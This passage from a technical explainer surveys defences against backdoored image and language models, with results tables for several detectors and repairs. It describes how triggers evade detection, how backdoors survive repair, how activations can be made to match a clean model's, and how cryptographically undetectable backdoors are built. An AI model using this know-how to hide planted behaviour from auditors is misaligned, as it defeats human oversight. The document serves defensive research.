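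Neural Cleanse and DECREE both assume a compact trigger. Neural Cleanse compares the trigger's size with the sizes of the patterns for other classes, while DECREE compares it with a fixed limit. The Poison-then-Hide trigger covers the whole picture but changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, so a search that penalises area and ignores faintness is unlikely to find it.

| Detector | Clean models flagged | Tampered models flagged before fine-tuning | Tampered models flagged after fine-tuning |
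|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| DECREE | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Even the one detection was doubtful, because the real target class wasn't among the five that Neural Cleanse ranked as most suspicious. But five models is a small sample. A detector that catches 45% of tampered models would miss all five about one time in 20.

CLIP-Inspector did much better. It also reconstructs a trigger, using pictures unlike those in the victim's task, and uses the reconstruction to repair the model. Jin and colleagues had to modify it because it was designed for CLIP models adapted in a different way. It flagged all five tampered CLIP models, and the repair lowered attack success to 2.15%, with clean accuracy at 95.07%. With 45 classes, a trigger that does nothing would succeed about 2% of the time, so the repair seems to have removed the whole effect.

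However, the method works only on CLIP. Jin and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for clean CLIP models and don't report whether the backdoor returned after more fine-tuning, as it did with other repairs.

### Testing the head with random numbers

Searching for a trigger can be slow. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) cite a case in which Neural Cleanse took more than eight days to inspect a model with 250 classes. Their method, HTell, takes about 13 milliseconds per model because it needs no images and doesn't search for a trigger. It feeds random feature vectors into the model's head and checks whether one class gets unusually strong responses.

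The toy classifier shows why this can work. If each of the three features is a random number between 0 and 1, the original head picks "stop" and "speed limit" half the time each. The tampered head, whose speed-limit row is (0, 1, 5), picks "speed limit" 29 times in 30. The planted weight has no effect on ordinary pictures because their third feature is zero, but the third feature of a random vector is almost never zero.

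In a real network, the random vectors have to resemble the features the head normally receives. HTell passes a few images of pure noise through the extractor to find the range of the features. If they are never negative, it draws the random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1. Otherwise, it usually draws them from a bell curve centred on zero.

Yu and colleagues tested HTell on more than 6,000 backdoored models and over 700 clean ones, covering 21 kinds of attack. It caught 99.03% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of the clean ones. That is good for a quick first check, but on a public hub most of its alarms would still be false. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, a scan of 100,000 models would correctly flag about 99 and wrongly flag about 2,100.

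The method can also miss a tampered extractor. In the toy example of feature matching, the victim trains the same head whether the extractor is genuine or tampered, so probing it with random vectors gives the same results. The HTell benchmark includes some backdoored extractors, and real ones may leave traces in the head because they don't match features perfectly, but the attack doesn't require any. If the attacker publishes an extractor without a head, the victim has nothing to probe until they train one.

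### Screening each input

DeDe checks inputs while the classifier is in use. The defender trains a second network, called a decoder, to rebuild a picture from its feature vector. If an input differs greatly from its rebuilt version, DeDe rejects it.

Rebuilding an input from its feature vector and comparing the result with the original is well suited to detecting feature-matching attacks. In the toy example, a stop sign with the sticker gets the vector (0, 2, 0). A decoder trained on clean pictures would turn that vector into a speed-limit sign, which would look nothing like the input.

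On Poison-then-Hide, the filter lowered attack success from 87.05% to 17.68% on ResNet-50 and from 53.42% to 6.97% on CLIP, but it did so by rejecting most pictures of every kind.

| Extractor | Clean pictures accepted | Triggered pictures accepted | Attack success among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21% | about 19% | 96% |
| CLIP | 11% | about 11% | 66% |

The middle column is the success rate after filtering divided by the success rate among accepted pictures. DeDe accepted triggered pictures almost as often as clean ones, so it was barely better than rejecting pictures at random. Jin and colleagues were right to report all these rates, because the drop to 17.68% alone would have looked like a success.

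### Pruning and distillation

In fine-pruning, the defender runs clean pictures through the model, measures the average activity of each channel (a group of units that detects one pattern across the picture) and sets the least active channels to zero. In the toy classifier, this would remove the third feature and make the planted head weight harmless.

Jin and colleagues tried pruning a fifth of the channels in each of the later convolutional layers, both before and after the victim's fine-tuning.

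| Treatment | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 92.87% | 87.05% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 92.22% | 60.46% |
| Fine-tuning, then pruning | 61.69% | 20.13% |
| Fine-tuning, then pruning, then more clean training | 92.38% | 47.63% |

Pruning the fine-tuned model weakened the backdoor but also ruined the classifier's accuracy. The victim would naturally retrain the model to recover the accuracy, and retraining brought the attack success rate back to nearly 48%.

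MIMIC uses distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. The defender trains the suspect extractor to produce feature vectors that point in the same direction as those of a clean reference extractor, and to respond to the same regions of each picture. MIMIC gives more weight to layers that carry more information about the final feature vector.

The next table shows attack success rates. Half the tests used a clean extractor as the reference. The other half used a pruned version of the suspect model, since many victims won't have a clean extractor.

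| Model repaired | Reference | After MIMIC | After more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | Clean | 0.33% | 19.93% |
| As released | Pruned | 3.80% | 47.49% |
| Fine-tuned by the victim | Clean | 0.33% | 6.70% |
| Fine-tuned by the victim | Pruned | 2.89% | 25.06% |

The clean reference gave much better results. But a victim who has a clean copy of the released extractor can use that copy and discard the suspect one. Distillation makes more sense when the suspect model contains something the clean copy lacks, such as expensive fine-tuning by another company.

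A third repair, MARTINI, reconstructs triggered pictures and retrains the model to label them correctly. It lowered accuracy from 92.21% to 61.97% without reducing attack success, which stayed above 99%. After more training on clean data, accuracy recovered to 91.83%, but the attack still succeeded 81.50% of the time. MARTINI depends on finding the trigger, so it probably failed for the same reason as Neural Cleanse and DECREE.

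### Why the attack comes back after repair

The attack success rate can fall to zero while much of the backdoor remains. In the section on full fine-tuning, the toy extractor had a planted weight a = 2, and the sticker stopped working once a fell to 1. Suppose a repair lowers a to 0.9. The extractor then maps a stop sign with the sticker to (1.1, 0.9, 0), and the classifier correctly labels it "stop" with a probability of 0.55. The measured success rate is zero, but 45% of the planted weight remains, and the attack works again if later training raises a by slightly more than 0.1.

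Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, measured how much of a backdoor remains after repair in models that describe pictures. They identified the directions in the weights that carried the backdoor and compared the size of the changes along them before and after repair. Four existing methods, including clean fine-tuning and fine-pruning, left at least 93% of the squared size in place, and sometimes increased it. The attacks and models differed from those in the Poison-then-Hide work, so these results don't prove that the same thing happened there.

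Later training can also rebuild a backdoor that shares features with the real task. Pruning the aerial-photograph classifier damaged the backdoor and lowered accuracy, and further training restored both. This can happen even if the victim's data contain no triggers, as the section on full fine-tuning explained.

Part of the attack's returning success may be unrelated to the planted weights, because an optimised trigger like the one in Poison-then-Hide might still cause errors on some pictures after a perfect repair.

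Similar problems arise when developers try to make language models forget hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A low attack success rate straight after repair is therefore weak evidence that the tampering is gone, so a victim should fine-tune the repaired model and test it again.

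### Subtracting the backdoor from the weights

Some newer repairs are designed to find and remove the change in the weights that carries the backdoor. TBAR, a method from *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues, 2025), deliberately strengthens the backdoor, measures how the weights changed, and then moves them in the opposite direction.

Let θ_b be the weights of the backdoored model. The defender trains it briefly on triggered pictures labelled with the target class, which gives new weights θ_b+t. The repaired weights are

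θ_b − α (θ_b+t − θ_b)

In the toy extractor, this extra training might raise a from 2 to 2.5. The difference is 0.5, so subtracting it four times (α = 4) from the original 2 brings a to zero. The defender chooses α by testing several values on a validation set. If the backdoor and the real task depend on separate directions in the weights, the subtraction leaves ordinary answers mostly unchanged.

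Abdelraheem and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on three sets of photographs, with 3% of the training pictures poisoned. To repair the models, they used 2,000 pictures containing the real trigger. These are the results for ImageNet.

| Trigger | Success before | Success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 93.56% | 1.96% | 67.23% | 63.85% |
| Blended noise | 99.91% | 0% | 67.50% | 66.06% |
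| Warping | 99.86% | 0% | 67.64% | 65.77% |

The repaired models keep 95% to 98% of their accuracy, but these figures understate the loss because CLIP already scored 59.58% before fine-tuning. In the patch test, fine-tuning added 7.65 percentage points and the repair removed 3.38 of them, or 44% of the gain.

A victim usually doesn't know the trigger unless somebody has already caught the attack. When the trigger is unknown, TBAR uses one found by inversion. Abdelraheem and colleagues report that this also removed backdoors from CLIP while keeping over 90% of clean accuracy. It presumably fails when inversion finds the wrong pattern, as DECREE's inversion did with Poison-then-Hide.

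To use OrthoPurify, Yang and colleagues' method, the victim needs the weights from before the suspect fine-tuning and a few clean examples, but not the trigger. If W₀ is a layer's original weight matrix and W the suspect one, the change is ΔW = W − W₀. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition breaks this change into separate directions, ordered from most to least important.

The defender then fine-tunes the original weights on clean data for a few steps and does the same calculation for that change. In tests with six attacks, most of the leading directions in the two changes were within 30 degrees of each other. One differed by more than 70 degrees, and removing it stopped the attack. For a single suspect direction d of length one, the repair is

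W_repaired = W − (ΔW d) dᵀ

After this projection, an input along d gets the response W₀d, as it did before the suspect fine-tuning. The effects of fine-tuning remain in other directions. Zehavi and colleagues used the same kind of projection to plant backdoors in face-recognition networks, but here it acts on the change in the weights.

The table shows how often three triggers still worked on LLaVA, a model that describes pictures.

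| Repair | Patch | Blended pattern | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.9% | 98.6% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 98.4% | 93.2% | 96.3% |
| Fine-pruning | 0.6% | 86.9% | 52.3% |
| OrthoPurify | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OrthoPurify used 64 clean examples and eight training steps. It also reduced the success rate to 0% for all six attacks on a second model and on a question-answering task. Clean fine-tuning sometimes worked on the second model, but it made the model much worse at answering ordinary questions. In one test, it lowered attack success from 97.46% to 0.20% and the score on ordinary questions from 83.56 to 8.66.

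Yang and colleagues also tested BadVision, which tampers only with the image extractor. OrthoPurify lowered its success rate from 96.88% to 6.84%, compared with a false-alarm rate of 2.73% for a clean model. They then tested an attacker who knows about the defence and forces the backdoor to stay close to the clean directions. The defence still worked with a stricter angle limit. When they forced the backdoor any closer, the backdoor failed even without the defence.

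These are the strongest repair results here, but they depend on trustworthy original weights. If the attacker published the original model, W₀ already contains the backdoor and the subtraction leaves it in place. Poison-then-Hide works this way, and neither OrthoPurify nor TBAR appears to have a published test against it.

### Finding backdoors in language models

Language models are harder to search because a trigger can be almost any text and the planted behaviour can be almost any output. But the defender also has extra clues. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so a defender can sometimes get the model to reproduce parts of them. Triggers also cause distinctive patterns in the model's output probabilities and in its attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier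 tokens influence the next one. The paper's scanner uses these clues to reconstruct triggers.

Detecting that a model may be poisoned is easier than identifying the backdoor. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (ICML 2026) compares detection methods on many kinds of backdoor, including one designed to avoid detection. In its tests, some methods flagged poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes how a backdoor can evade detection. The attacker trains the model so that its internal activations on poisoned text are identical to a clean model's, which removes the signal many detectors use.

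A defender who knows the planted action may still be unable to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with a known action and tried to find the situation that causes it, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic cases.

A defender could also try to suppress a backdoor while the model runs. Activation steering adds a chosen list of numbers to the model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built the steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had used in earlier work on detecting hidden behaviour. This direction worked no better than random ones, and no single steering adjustment switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them.

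A direction built from the actual trigger worked better, but a real user wouldn't know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers. A defender who ran only those tests might think a repair was harmless even though the model could no longer write properly.

Detectors built for one kind of tampering can do better. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues studied backdoors made by editing a handful of neurons. AI agents built detectors that caught 91.4% of the edited models without a clean copy for comparison. The detectors also wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean models.

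### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as most experts believe. The failure of existing detectors is weaker evidence, since somebody might invent a better one.

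One construction uses digital signatures, which are numbers that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The malicious trainer adds a component to the classifier that reads part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component changes the classifier's answer. With the secret key, the attacker can slightly alter any input so that it carries a valid signature.

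A tester who can only send inputs and read the answers would have to forge a signature to distinguish this classifier from one without the backdoor, so this kind of testing can't feasibly find the backdoor if signatures are infeasible to forge. The construction works for any classifier, but a tester who can examine the network might notice the component that checks signatures.

Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and training data. It applies to a simple model with a random, frozen extractor and a trained linear head. Each feature is

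φ_i(x) = cos(2π (g_i · x + b_i))

where g_i is a list of random numbers and b_i is a random constant. An honest trainer draws g_i from a bell curve. The malicious trainer picks a secret direction s and draws each g_i so that g_i · s is always very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or −1.5. Adding s to an input then moves every cosine by about half a turn:

φ_i(x + s) ≈ −φ_i(x)

For example, if g_i · x + b_i is 0.1, the feature is 0.81. Adding 0.5 to that sum changes the feature to −0.81. The score of a linear head without a bias is w · φ(x), so it changes sign too, and a two-class classifier that decides by the score's sign gives the opposite answer. As with feature matching, the attack works whatever weights such a head has learned, even though no one tampered with its training.

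To detect the backdoor, a tester would have to distinguish these lists of numbers from ordinary random ones. This is a version of the continuous learning with errors problem. An efficient solution would also give an efficient quantum algorithm for problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on those lattice problems being hard.

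The theorem shows only that certain backdoors are undetectable under certain conditions. The signature construction hides the backdoor only from testers who can't look inside the network. For testers who can, the proof covers much simpler models than ResNet or DINOv3. The theorem also assumes that the tester has no untampered copy of the same model, because comparing the two would immediately show that their numbers differ. A victim could also prevent the attack on random features by drawing the random numbers themselves.

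A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. Replacing a model's head is an everyday example. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical version that relies on known structure in the correct answers, which the attacker can't change.

In the simplest case, inputs are lists of bits, and the correct answer f is a linear function of them, with addition that wraps around so that 1 + 1 = 0. For any list of random bits r,

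f(x) = f(x + r) + f(r)

The defender picks a string of random bits r, asks the suspect model for its answers on x + r and on r instead of on x, and adds the two answers. Each of these inputs looks random on its own, so a trigger in x has no special effect. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, both answers are right at least 98% of the time. The defender can repeat this with new random bits and take the majority answer.

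Nobody knows a rule like this for telling stop signs from speed-limit signs, and adding two pictures together doesn't usually produce a meaningful one. The result shows that undetectable backdoors aren't necessarily permanent, but it doesn't yet provide a practical defence for ordinary image classifiers.

### What a victim can do without detecting anything

The victim can avoid many of these attacks by carefully choosing the source of each part. For a downloaded extractor, they should check who made it and check the file itself. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint.

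The hash has to come from somewhere the attacker couldn't change. An intruder who replaces a model on a hub may be able to replace the hash on the same page. A digital signature helps because the intruder would need the maker's secret key to forge one. The victim should also record the exact version they checked, since the files in a repository can change while its name stays the same.

Training a new head from random weights removes any weights planted in the old one, so the victim doesn't have to decide whether the old head was tampered with.

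If another company fine-tuned the model, the victim can compare it with a trusted copy of the original. Any part the company says it froze should match exactly. Yang and colleagues point out that this comparison exposes unauthorised changes to public components. The victim can then restore the trusted component without working out what the change was for.

Parts that the company did train will differ from the base model for legitimate reasons, so the comparison is harder to interpret. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that differences in activations on the first few tokens of random text can reveal what a language model was fine-tuned on. Shone and Dunlap found that comparing individual neurons with those of the base model also helps auditors discover hidden behaviour. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues for analysing the weights directly,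 because a defender is unlikely to have examples of an unknown trigger.

If no trusted copy exists, the defender can try to make a substitute. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* trains a clean model to match the suspect's internal activations on ordinary text. The substitute learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, so the remaining differences between the two help locate the backdoor. The defender still needs a clean model to start from.

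A victim can sometimes check a model's architecture with a mathematical proof. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* describes altered architectures that leak data between users whose requests are processed together. Its defence analyses the model's structure to prove that one user's input can't affect another's output. The proof doesn't rule out a trigger in a user's own input that changes that same user's output. The researchers also found more than 200 models on Hugging Face that leaked data between users by accident.

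| Precaution | Threat it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the maker's signature and the file's hash | Somebody altered the file after publication | The maker tampered with it or used poisoned data |
| Training a new head from random weights | Planted weights in the supplied head | The extractor is tampered with |
| Restoring frozen parts from a trusted copy | The company that fine-tuned the model altered its extractor | The trusted copy already has a backdoor, or the trained parts do |
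| Loading the weights into a standard architecture from a trusted library | Extra paths or code supplied with the model | The weights themselves are tampered with |
| Checking the weights in memory again while the model runs | Rowhammer changed bits after loading | The weights were already tampered with when loaded |

None of these precautions protects against poisoned fine-tuning data, which the victim has to control or clean separately, or against patterns that fool an untampered extractor.
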